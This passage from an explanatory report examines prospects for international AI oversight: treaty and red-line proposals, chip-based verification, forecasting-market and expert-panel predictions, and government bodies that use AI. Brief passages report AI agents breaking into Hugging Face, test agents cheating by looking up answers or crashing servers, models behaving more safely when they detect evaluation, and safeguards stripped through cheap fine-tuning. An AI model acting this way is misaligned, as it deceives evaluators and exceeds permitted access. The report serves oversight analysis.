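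The chips agreement is supposed to give countries a reason to join, because those outside it could not buy the best hardware. This works only if they have no other supplier. Trump pointed to this weakness in November when he said of the Chinese, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ). The incentive would be weakest for China, whose participation matters most, and strongest for countries that have no chip industry and are unlikely to train a frontier model anyway.

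### A conditional treaty and a call for red lines

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements on AI safety published since 2023 and then outlined a treaty of their own. It would set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers that exceeded the threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper sets no date but argues that governments could implement some of these measures immediately.

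The route is attractive because the institutes and the network already exist. But most of the institutes cannot compel developers even in their own countries, so each government would have to pass a law before its institute could enforce a pause. Member countries would also have to decide whether institutes abroad could stop a company in their territory. The treaty would turn the institutes into regulators, although they have been moving towards measurement.

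The proposals in the review also set widely different thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations, a 10,000-fold range. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that used about 2 × 10^21 operations. One proposal would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25, only slightly more than GPT-4 needed. The FRONTIER Act in Congress starts at 10^26. Negotiators would also have to keep revising the threshold as better methods let developers do more with less computing. The review cites suggestions for revising it as rarely as once a year or as often as every couple of months, and treaty conferences seldom work that quickly.

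A pause would also require evidence that governments accept, and current tests may not provide it. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Others want developers to prove that their models are safe. Requiring proof of safety would stop far more models, because nobody yet knows how to supply it.

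The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the most urgent deadline. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched it at the UN in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. Their suggested bans include one on AI control of nuclear weapons and one on systems that copy themselves without human approval. They also wanted strong enforcement.

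With a few weeks left in 2026, the closest thing to a red line between the two leading AI powers was an agreement on military decisions that Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached. It had no published text and no means of enforcement. The end-of-2026 deadline was probably never realistic for an enforceable agreement, since the Biological Weapons Convention took six years and still has no inspectors.

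Red lines may nevertheless be easier to agree on than a general treaty. Chesterman's essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), in which the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds that bans on particular harms have worked better than bans on techniques. The difficulty is defining the harm. Maas thinks a ban on AI in nuclear command is gaining support, and it helps that the forbidden act is fairly clear. Chesterman considers the lack of red lines for uncontrollable AI the main gap in global governance, but "uncontrollable" is much harder to define in a way an inspector could check.

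### American opposition and rivalry with China

The United States objects mainly to international organisations, and less to agreements. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from dozens of international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI. Ten months later he was promising that "the two of us", meaning himself and Xi, would put guardrails in place.

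A new president takes office in January 2029 and could reverse the policy, but the Constitution would still require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty. A president could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but a later president could leave it just as easily.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump feels free to discuss AI with China because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan still calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). If he is right about Trump's reasons, the talks could become harder as China catches up. They could also become easier, since the United States had little interest in limiting its own nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union had them too.

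Disputes over chips could interrupt the talks at any time. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on chip sales, and China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027. Most plans for verifying an AI agreement depend on counting chips, and China is unlikely to let foreigners count its chips while the United States is trying to limit how many it has.

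Talks on autonomous weapons show that rivalry can slow progress even in an established forum. The subject reached the agenda of a UN weapons convention in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman describes the progress as halting at best, with long arguments over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon or as meaningful human control. Governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they became more able to deploy such weapons.

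In the Global Digital Compact, which came out of the 2024 summit, governments made commitments of their own but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Yet Chesterman argues that private firms now make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it. States can still force companies to comply, as the American restrictions on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. That episode also suggests that the US government would be reluctant to share this power with an international agency.

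### How an agency could check compliance

Most verification plans start with the chips in large data centres. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would not answer in time. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company keeps its methods secret.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building the checks into the chips. Each chip would keep a signed record of how much computing it had done, and an agency would compare these records with what developers had declared. Unusual patterns, missing reports or credible complaints would lead to closer scrutiny. A country or company that kept breaking the rules would lose its certification, and governments could then cut off its access to hardware.

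By the paper's own account, much of this does not exist yet. Most current systems for running programs in a protected part of a computer work on ordinary processors, which in one set of tests were on average 12 times slower than the graphics chips that AI uses. Proving how much computing a whole training run used, without revealing anything else, is still a research problem. The plan also needs cooperation from Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make most advanced chips.

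Older chips would stay outside the system, but their share of computing power might shrink quickly. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips carried the safeguards, older chips would supply only a quarter of the total after two years. But a government that wanted to cheat would collect those older chips. Smuggling is already a problem. In 2025 US prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

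Inspections of data centres would miss some dangerous changes to a model, because those changes need almost no computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how researchers removed a model's safeguards for less than 20 cents by training it on ten carefully chosen examples.

Governments might also fear the verification system itself. Chips that can report on their use might also let someone abroad switch them off, so even American allies could hesitate to buy them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, just as more than one person must authorise the use of a nuclear weapon. This would reassure smaller countries, but it would also let each party block enforcement.

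### Does a strong agency need a crisis first?

Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He regards climate change as a warning, because governments still find it difficult to act even though scientists largely agree about the problem. There is less agreement about AI, and the technology moves faster. But he mentions the ozone treaty as a case of quick action.

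Belfield expects institutions to grow from what governments have already built. Once several countries have rules for frontier models, each has a reason to close loopholes and to stop others from gaining an advantage through weaker rules. Human rights law offers some support for this view, since governments began with broad commitments that required little of them and took on stronger obligations later.

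Crises have done less to speed up the creation of international institutions than Chesterman's examples suggest. The first large gas attack of the First World War took place at Ypres in 1915, but international chemical weapons inspectors did not start work until 1997. The Baruch Plan failed despite the bombing of Hiroshima. The Financial Stability Board did form quickly after the 2008 crisis, but largely because it grew out of an existing forum.

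Forums that meet without a crisis have a poor record of gaining powers, as the autonomous weapons group shows after nearly a decade and the Biological Weapons Convention after more than 50 years. A strong AI agency before 2041 therefore probably needs a serious shock and a forum ready to take on more work when the shock comes. The network of institutes is the best candidate for the technical work, but it excludes China. The US–China dialogue includes the right governments but has hardly started.

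The events of 2026 fit this pattern on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the plan for a US–China incident channel followed about two months later. The break-in may have helped bring about the plan, although the two governments had other reasons to talk.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but they did not begin inspecting each other's missile sites until 1988.

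## What forecasters and expert panels expect

In June 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 47 per cent chance that an international agency to oversee AI would exist before 2030. That seems high, because earlier international bodies with inspectors took a median of 12 years to start, and nobody had begun negotiating one for AI. Foreign policy experts surveyed around the same time expected little common regulation even by 2035. The two groups may disagree less than these results suggest, because they answered very different questions.

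The most recent forecasts date from July 2026 at the latest, so they predate the White House Accord, the plan for a US–China dialogue and the Democrats' victories in November.

### An international agency or a US–China treaty

Metaculus combines probabilities from volunteers into a single community forecast. Its question *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* opened in October 2023, a few months after the UN Secretary-General and others called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Another question, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, has an earlier deadline and requires at least three G7 countries to take part. The June 2026 forecasts appear in a list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*.

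| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "International AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative AI systems" before 2030 | Early 2025 | 69 | 50% |
| The same | June 2026 | 87 | 47% |
| "New international organization focused on AI safety" with at least three G7 countries, before 2029 | June 2026 | 90 | 49% |
| The same | July 2026, possibly earlier | 86 | 35% |
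| US–China treaty limiting artificial general intelligence, signed before 2030 | June 2026 | 110 | 5% |

The forecast for an IAEA-like agency should probably have fallen further. If the chance is the same each year, a 50 per cent chance over five years implies a 38 per cent chance over the three and a half years that remained in June 2026. In the meantime, the United States had also told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Forecasters may have had reasons to become more optimistic about the remaining years, but it is at least as likely that many of them never updated their first forecast.

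The two values for the G7 question differ by 14 points, and it is unclear which is newer. The number of forecasters on a Metaculus question normally rises over time, so the 35 per cent may be the older forecast despite its later date. Most of the considerations listed beside that forecast concern American opposition to AI safety agreements, but one is that AI-related disasters could force governments to cooperate.

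Metaculus also has two questions about a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* requires both countries to be parties, which normally means they have ratified the treaty. The other question requires only that they sign it. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus collection of related questions, included both in October 2025.

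| Treaty question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Party to" | October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| "Party to" | October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| "Signed" | October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Probably "signed" | June 2026 | 31 | 12% | 36% | 45% |

Metaculus listed the June 2026 forecast as "US-China AI Treaty", a short title that fits either question. The "signed" version is the better match because both entries had one comment and the number of forecasters had grown only slightly.

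Signing should be more likely than joining, because it comes first and a legislature can still refuse to ratify, as the US Senate did with the nuclear test-ban treaty. The 10-to-15-point gap in October 2025 is therefore reasonable, although only about two dozen people answered each question, and different people may have answered each one.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the forecast probability of a signed treaty before 2030 fell by more than half, while the probability for 2035 fell only from 40 to 36 per cent. If these are the same question, forecasters mostly shifted the chance of a treaty to later years.

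Forecasters put the chance of an IAEA-like agency existing before 2030 at 47 per cent, and the chance of a US–China treaty on AI development at 12 per cent. These forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the agency is weak, because at least 35 of the 47 percentage points must come from cases where it exists without the treaty. Such an agency might share test methods or certify other countries' rules, but it would have little power over the two countries with the most capable developers.

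### A US regulator or federal AI rules

Questions about a US regulator are more common on Manifold, where users trade with play money and a contract's price serves as a probability. The table shows the last known price for each market. The number of traders is missing where Manifold showed only a price in a list of related markets.

| Event | Date of price | Traders | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency to regulate AI by the end of 2024 | September 2024 | 25 | 13% |
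| US regulation of AI development by the end of 2025 | December 2025 | – | 15% |
| US body that the press calls an "FDA for AI" by the end of 2027 | February 2026 | – | 16% |
| Licence required to develop frontier models by 2028 | February 2026 | – | 49% |
| Law restricting models above a certain size or computing power, before 3 January 2027 | February 2026 | 18 | 26% |
| New AI safety requirement by law or executive order in 2026 | May 2026 | 34 | 26% |
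| Binding rules for models like Claude Mythos 5 by the end of 2026 | June 2026 | 7 | 35% |
| Moratorium on most state AI regulation at any time before 2030 | December 2025 | 5 | 34% |

The probability of a licensing requirement, listed beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, is 49 per cent, much higher than the others. Congress could require licences without creating a new regulator by giving the job to an existing department. Even so, 49 per cent looks too high for early 2026. The first draft of the Great American AI Act, which came months later, would have licensed auditors but let developers train models without a licence.

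Some prices are less plausible still. In February 2026, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 66 per cent chance that Congress would sort AI applications into risk categories, with different rules for each, before 3 January 2027. The EU's AI Act, which has the same central idea, took more than three years to pass. By 4 December, US lawmakers had not agreed on even the core of a narrower law.

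Manifold's market *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* is relevant to whether a federal regulator will be created, because industry wants federal law to override state AI rules in return for accepting one. But the market would also count a moratorium that Congress passed without creating a regulator, and with only five traders, its forecast is weak evidence either way.

### Even odds of a blocked release by 2030

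The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest regular survey of AI experts. Its 339 experts answer monthly surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 per cent by 2030.

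If each date means the end of the year, these figures imply that the chance of a first restriction, given that none has happened yet, is about 11 per cent a year until the end of 2028, 18 per cent a year in 2029 and 2030, and 16 per cent a year from 2031 to 2034. The experts therefore expected the pressure on governments to rise during the late 2020s and then stay roughly level.

Panellists who expected an early restriction cited the EU's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, due to begin in August 2026, and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' own restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The events of June 2026 support both sides, because the US government intervened,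 but only after Anthropic had released its models.

The export controls came two days after the survey closed. They did not count under the panel's criteria because they suspended access to models that were already public.

Within two weeks, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to delay a wider release, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. This case is harder to classify because it was a government restriction only if a request that a company feels unable to refuse counts as one. If it does, the event that the median expert expected by 2030 happened about two weeks after the survey.

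The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, doubted that experts' probabilities are accurate enough for their timelines to be informative, and found their reasons more useful. That seems too harsh for the release question, where a forecaster needs some number, but the reasons do make it clearer which news should change that number.

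### Experts on global governance

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions in several rounds, usually so that they can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes a version intended to expose disagreements about policy. The researchers invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in April 2024. The first round drew 22 responses and the second 19, from 29 people in all. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second worked in industry.

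One first-round statement was that "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist by the end of the decade, through treaties or bodies such as the UN. Respondents rated its probability on a five-point scale:

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5% | 1 |
| Unlikely | 32% | 7 |
| Neutral | 36% | 8 |
| Likely | 23% | 5 |
| Very likely | 5% | 1 |

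Twenty-eight per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely and 37 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely, a difference of two people, but 86 per cent considered it desirable. Ojanen and colleagues found that experts also wanted citizen participation in AI governance more than they expected it. Respondents doubted the UN in particular. In the second round, they rated its importance as a forum for cooperation on AI at an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for international standards bodies.

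The panel was only slightly more hopeful about the EU's AI Office. The average answer to whether it would become a powerful enforcement agency within five years was 3.2 out of 5. Two-thirds of respondents rated enough resources for enforcement as very important to keeping the EU's rules effective as technology changed, the highest share for any factor. The Office has since received its enforcement powers, so the forecast now depends partly on its money and staff.

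Respondents also thought governments were fairly unlikely to severely restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years. Ojanen and colleagues write that later events confirmed this. The export controls of June 2026 make that conclusion look premature, although they lasted less than three weeks and covered only two models.

A larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Respondents scored how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, where 100 meant that all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement and zero meant that each would run its own competing system. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a median score of 29, with more than 80 per cent of respondents choosing a score below 50.

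More than 70 per cent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and just as many thought a binding treaty would. Respondents considered a US–China agreement the most likely starting point for a wider binding agreement. Only 9 per cent expected an accident to have minimal effect. History gives less reason for confidence, since several large disasters led to no new body.

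The respondents were members and contacts of the council, and Brandt and Segal do not claim that this group represents experts in general. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent lived in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Far more rated themselves knowledgeable about international relations than about AI, which is arguably the right balance for this question.

An earlier workshop on AI policy is mainly of historical interest. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, held it over two days in 2023 with about 20 forecasters and specialists. Only five or six people answered each question, so Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new arguments could easily change them.

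One of the workshop's scenarios leads to a treaty. In 2026 terrorists use an AI system to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the public reaction leads to an international pause. The United States then promotes a ban on training runs above roughly 10^28 computing operations, and China accepts it in return for access to AI chips. The scenario assumes that China is at least five years behind. The Center for AI Safety noted that by mid-2026 a Chinese security company claimed to have an AI tool with the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. China would therefore have less reason to accept such terms.

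### How wording changes the answer

The same event can resolve one forecasting question as yes and leave another open. The table applies the criteria of several questions to events and proposals from 2026.

| Event | Question | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls on two Anthropic models | LEAP, on restricting a model's release | No, because the models were already public |
| The same | Manifold, on rules for models like Mythos 5 | No, because the criteria exclude it by name |
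| June order on early access to models | Manifold, on a new safety requirement in 2026 | Probably not, because taking part is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, if it passed | Manifold, on an "FDA for AI" | Only if two major news outlets used that comparison |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Metaculus, on a body with three G7 members | No, because no G7 country had signed its agreement |
| The same | Manifold, on an international AI watchdog | Unclear |

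Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) counts only a new statute or a final binding rule from a federal agency. It excludes executive orders, draft rules, voluntary frameworks and individual enforcement actions, which are the ways the US government has dealt with frontier models. One trader, apparently automated, bought "no" at 35 per cent because, given these exclusions, it put the chance of "yes" at 15 to 18 per cent and the chance of a statute at about 3 per cent. With a few weeks left in the year, "no" looked almost certain.

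Executive orders can count for Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, but only if they impose a safety requirement on private companies that depends on a model's general capability. A rule about medical chatbots or deepfakes would not count.

Manifold's *Will a regulatory body modeled on the FDA regulate AI* has a different problem, because its outcome depends partly on how journalists describe a regulator. The market, which puts the probability at 16 per cent, would resolve to yes if at least two mainstream outlets described a US body as an "FDA for AI" or something similar, even if the body regulated just one aspect of AI. A strong regulator would not count if journalists compared it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead.

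The least certain case is Manifold's market *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*, which had a price of 64 per cent in December 2025 and a deadline of 30 May 2027. The body must resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and at least two authoritative news sources must confirm that it has come into force, but neither the United States nor China has to join. China's World AI Cooperation Organization might qualify, but it has no inspectors, so the answer could depend on whether newspapers call it a watchdog.

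Criteria can also change after trading starts. Manifold's *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI* originally required Congress to pass a law. A trader pointed out that presidents can create agencies too, and the question's creator agreed to count those if they had authority to regulate AI generally. The change helps make the question a better measure of oversight but is unfair to anyone who had bet only on whether Congress would act. The US testing centre still wouldn't count under the revised criteria, because it cannot compel developers.

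Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* had a smaller gap in its answer options, none of which covered a law that took effect on 31 December 2030. Its creator noticed the gap and fixed the wording, but few people check a question about 2030 that carefully.

Many of these differences arise because the questions cover different stages of establishment, so a forecast about one stage is a poor substitute for a forecast about another. Manifold's question on a federal agency would have resolved to yes on the day a founding law was signed, even if the agency opened years later. Its watchdog question requires a treaty in force, and LEAP's question requires a binding decision, which an existing agency could make.

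### How closed questions turned out

| Question | Late forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US and China party to an AI treaty in 2025 (Metaculus) | 1% in October 2024 | No |
| New US agency to regulate AI by the end of 2024 (Manifold) | 13% in September 2024 | No |
| US regulation of AI development by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | 15% in December 2025 | No |
| US law that substantively regulates AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1% at close | No |
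| Global Partnership on AI active in 2026 (Metaculus) | – | Yes |

Every question that required something new resolved to no. The two Manifold prices look too high in hindsight, especially the 15 per cent for a federal measure that had only weeks left to pass. Less than four months before its deadline, Manifold's *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI* still stood at 13 per cent, although no bill to create an agency was near passage.

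This record is weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. Even if the four probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, there would have been a 72 per cent chance that none of the four would happen. Anyone who gave every new institution a probability of zero would have scored better than the crowd without learning anything about when the first one might appear.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* has the most careful criteria of the group. A law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements aimed at it. Laws that only funded research, created study committees or defined terms did not count. RAND also ruled out the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, because it covers the publication of AI-generated content rather than AI systems. With looser criteria,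 the question could have resolved as yes for the same year.

RAND's final forecast of 1 per cent was correct, but by the time such a question closes, it is obvious that Congress has run out of time. A forecast made at least a year earlier would be a much better test of whether crowds can predict AI legislation.

The only yes concerns an existing intergovernmental forum, founded in 2020. In 2031, it had a 33 per cent chance of being active, according to the combined forecast of 14 people on Metaculus. That is pessimistic compared with the historical sample, in which about one international organisation in twelve ended within ten years. However, the forum has already become part of a joint arrangement with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and forecasters may have doubted that its separate name would survive.

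### Small crowds and distant deadlines

Manifold has also hosted a copy of Metaculus's question about an IAEA-like agency before 2030, with the same wording and deadline. Manifold traders put the probability at 66 per cent in December 2025, while Metaculus forecasters put it at 50 per cent in early 2025 and 47 per cent in June 2026. News can't easily explain the difference, because the Manifold figure dates from between the two Metaculus forecasts.

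Thin trading is a better explanation. The watchdog market priced at 64 per cent had about 20 traders and a total volume of 690 units of play money. Manifold gives new users 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have traded more than all the others combined.

Such errors last longer when deadlines are distant. If a contract on an event before 2030 is priced at 10 per cent and a trader knows the true chance is 5 per cent, buying "no" costs 90 units and returns 95 on average. The gain is about 5.6 per cent over four years, or 1.4 per cent a year, and the trader cannot use those units elsewhere unless someone buys the contract. Most people would rather trade on events due next month. Prices for unlikely, distant events therefore tend to stay too high. This is a problem for questions about new institutions, many of which are unlikely to form in any given period.

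Markets with real money and a near deadline attract more people. Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* records 499 traders and $110,000 in volume for a market that closed at the end of that year. That is only about $220 per trader, but the market had more than ten times as many traders as any Manifold market above whose trader numbers are known.

Metaculus forecasters do not tie up money, but they too wait years to learn their scores. A side question from September 2025 shows how much quick feedback matters. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) concerned the forecast for a safety organisation with three G7 members. It was open for one day, resolved eight days later and drew 84 forecasters, almost as many as the underlying question had in mid-2026. Some may have been bots, which the question allowed. The crowd gave a 43 per cent chance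 that the forecast would exceed 52 per cent, and the forecast did not. Forecasters can do well on such a question by studying other forecasters, without learning anything about governments.

### Do crowds and experts disagree?

The Policy Delphi looks more pessimistic than Metaculus, perhaps because of its answer scale. If "very unlikely" means a 5 per cent chance, "unlikely" 25, "neutral" 50, "likely" 75 and "very likely" 95, the 22 European experts gave robust global governance by 2030 an average chance of 48 per cent, almost the same as Metaculus's forecast for an agency. These values are arbitrary, and some people choose "neutral" because they have no opinion. Still, the study is only weak evidence that experts are more pessimistic than crowds.

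The American survey is not directly comparable either, because its median score of 29 out of 100 describes how coherent respondents expect governance to be, not the probability that an agency exists. An AI agency could open in a world that scored 29, since a score of 100 requires every major country to follow common, enforced rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 without anything close to that.

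The results also depend on who was asked and when. The Delphi respondents answered in the spring of 2024, before Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States from dozens of international bodies. They worked on European policy and had just watched the EU pass a major AI law. The American respondents answered two years later and knew more about international relations than about AI. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon are probably more likely to answer one about "transformative AI".

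The forecasts from Metaculus and LEAP conflict most clearly, because both give probabilities. LEAP's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that a major government would restrict one model's release by 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave almost the same chance that a new international agency would be created, with a deadline that may be a year earlier. An agency should be considerably less likely, because it needs many governments to agree, while a restriction needs a decision by only one, and the EU and the United States already have laws they could use. Unless LEAP's experts greatly underestimated how likely governments are to act, the Metaculus forecast is too high for any agency with real powers.

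## Oversight bodies that use AI themselves, and whether this makes them faster

AI can speed up parts of an oversight body's work, but governments have published little evidence that it helps create such bodies faster. The two best-known national projects, in the United Arab Emirates and Albania, were unfinished in November 2026. AI is already more useful for narrower jobs, such as sorting consultation responses and running tests on AI models.

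### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved an AI system for drafting and updating laws, along with a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the work, according to Al Ahdal's *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (2025). The system is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and government procedures, track each law's effects and suggest amendments. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports the government's claim that AI will speed up lawmaking, from research to enactment, by up to 70 per cent.

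The 70 per cent was still a target nineteen months later, when the newspaper Al Bayan reported on 20 November 2026 that the government was still developing the system and hoped to offer it to government bodies, legislators and lawyers in 2027. The target has no published baseline. Because it is worded as "up to" 70 per cent, a single simple law passed that much faster would meet it.

The UAE has moved quickly without the finished system. *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that the government had updated 90 per cent of federal legislation by January 2026, while the system was still in development. In June the country announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which absorbs three existing bodies and reports to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Merging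 existing offices by executive decision is a common way to create a body quickly and does not require AI.

Even a measured gain in speed in the UAE would be hard to apply elsewhere. The country's federal assembly can advise on bills but cannot block them, so research and drafting probably take a larger share of total lawmaking time than in Washington or Brussels.

Albania uses AI for a more limited kind of legal work, translating its laws and aligning them with EU law (Brojka, 2026, *AI in public Procurement*). AI is well suited to this because the EU has already written the text that Albania must match. The same tools would be less helpful to a legislature that hasn't decided what its law should do.

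### Albania's AI "minister"

Diella, Albania's AI "minister", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on a government website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The title is symbolic. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens.

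The procurement system behind the title is a serious project, but it is late. In 2025, according to Tirfax News, Rama said AI would handle 95 per cent of the procurement process and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026. By May 2026 the World Bank had just cleared the project's 450 pages of technical specifications, and Rama said construction could begin. Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, a government transcript, describes a plan for software to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, help write specifications and evaluate bids. Under that plan, anyone who objects to a result will be able to have the whole process reviewed by hand.

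An undated notice from the same agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives a later target, the autumn of the following year. If the notice dates from 2026, the project has slipped by most of a year. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model for centralised purchasing and a second AI assistant, called Gjoni, again without results.

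Rama's figures on competition are encouraging, but they describe tenders held before the new system existed, so they cannot show its effect. In Albania, 23.5 per cent of contracts had a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3 per cent, and the average tender attracted 3.7 bidders, compared with 3.2. If the figures are right, they are evidence that Albania's earlier, more ordinary reforms helped.

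Prosecutors have also accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on the accusations, but they illustrate a general weakness of automated supervision, which is that the software may depend on people who can be bribed. Whoever writes the specifications or controls the registers could favour a bidder before the software evaluates anything.

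### Consultation, testing, audits and treaties

In May 2025 the British government reported that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The themes it found were nearly identical to those officials had identified. The government also projected that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year across all consultations. Ministers still have to decide what to do about the responses.

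Oversight bodies use automation most when testing AI models. The British institute released a software framework called Inspect in 2024, which runs a model through many tasks and can use a second model to grade the answers. Evaluators can repeat the same test on each new model with little extra work. In late 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, described using AI to search records of its earlier tests for cheating. It found agents that had looked up solutions online or crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find. Staff would have needed a long time to read all those records.

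Faster testing is less valuable if evaluators can't see enough of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models, also warns of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave more safely during the test. Running many automated tests may not solve this, because they could all be misleading in the same way. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

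AI has a shorter and more mixed record in company inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, partly to help choose which sites to inspect first. Within weeks, some staff told reporters that it had cited nonexistent studies. Inspectors can check its citations, but doing so uses up some of the time saved.

The closest example among treaty bodies is the organisation for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has machine-learning software to help analysts match seismic signals to events. Better analysis does not give the organisation the power to inspect a suspicious site.

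### Abaluck's plan for AI evaluators inside laboratories

The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a much larger role for AI. Most plans for restricting dangerous models wait until a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that tests may measure the wrong abilities, or detect the right ones too late. He wants regulators to act on forecasts, in these steps:

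1. A government agency or its contractor builds several AI forecasting systems, called evaluators, from different frontier models.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. They also use prices from prediction markets.
3. Each evaluator separately estimates the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the developer carries on as planned.
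4. A rule fixed in advance combines the different risks into one headline figure.
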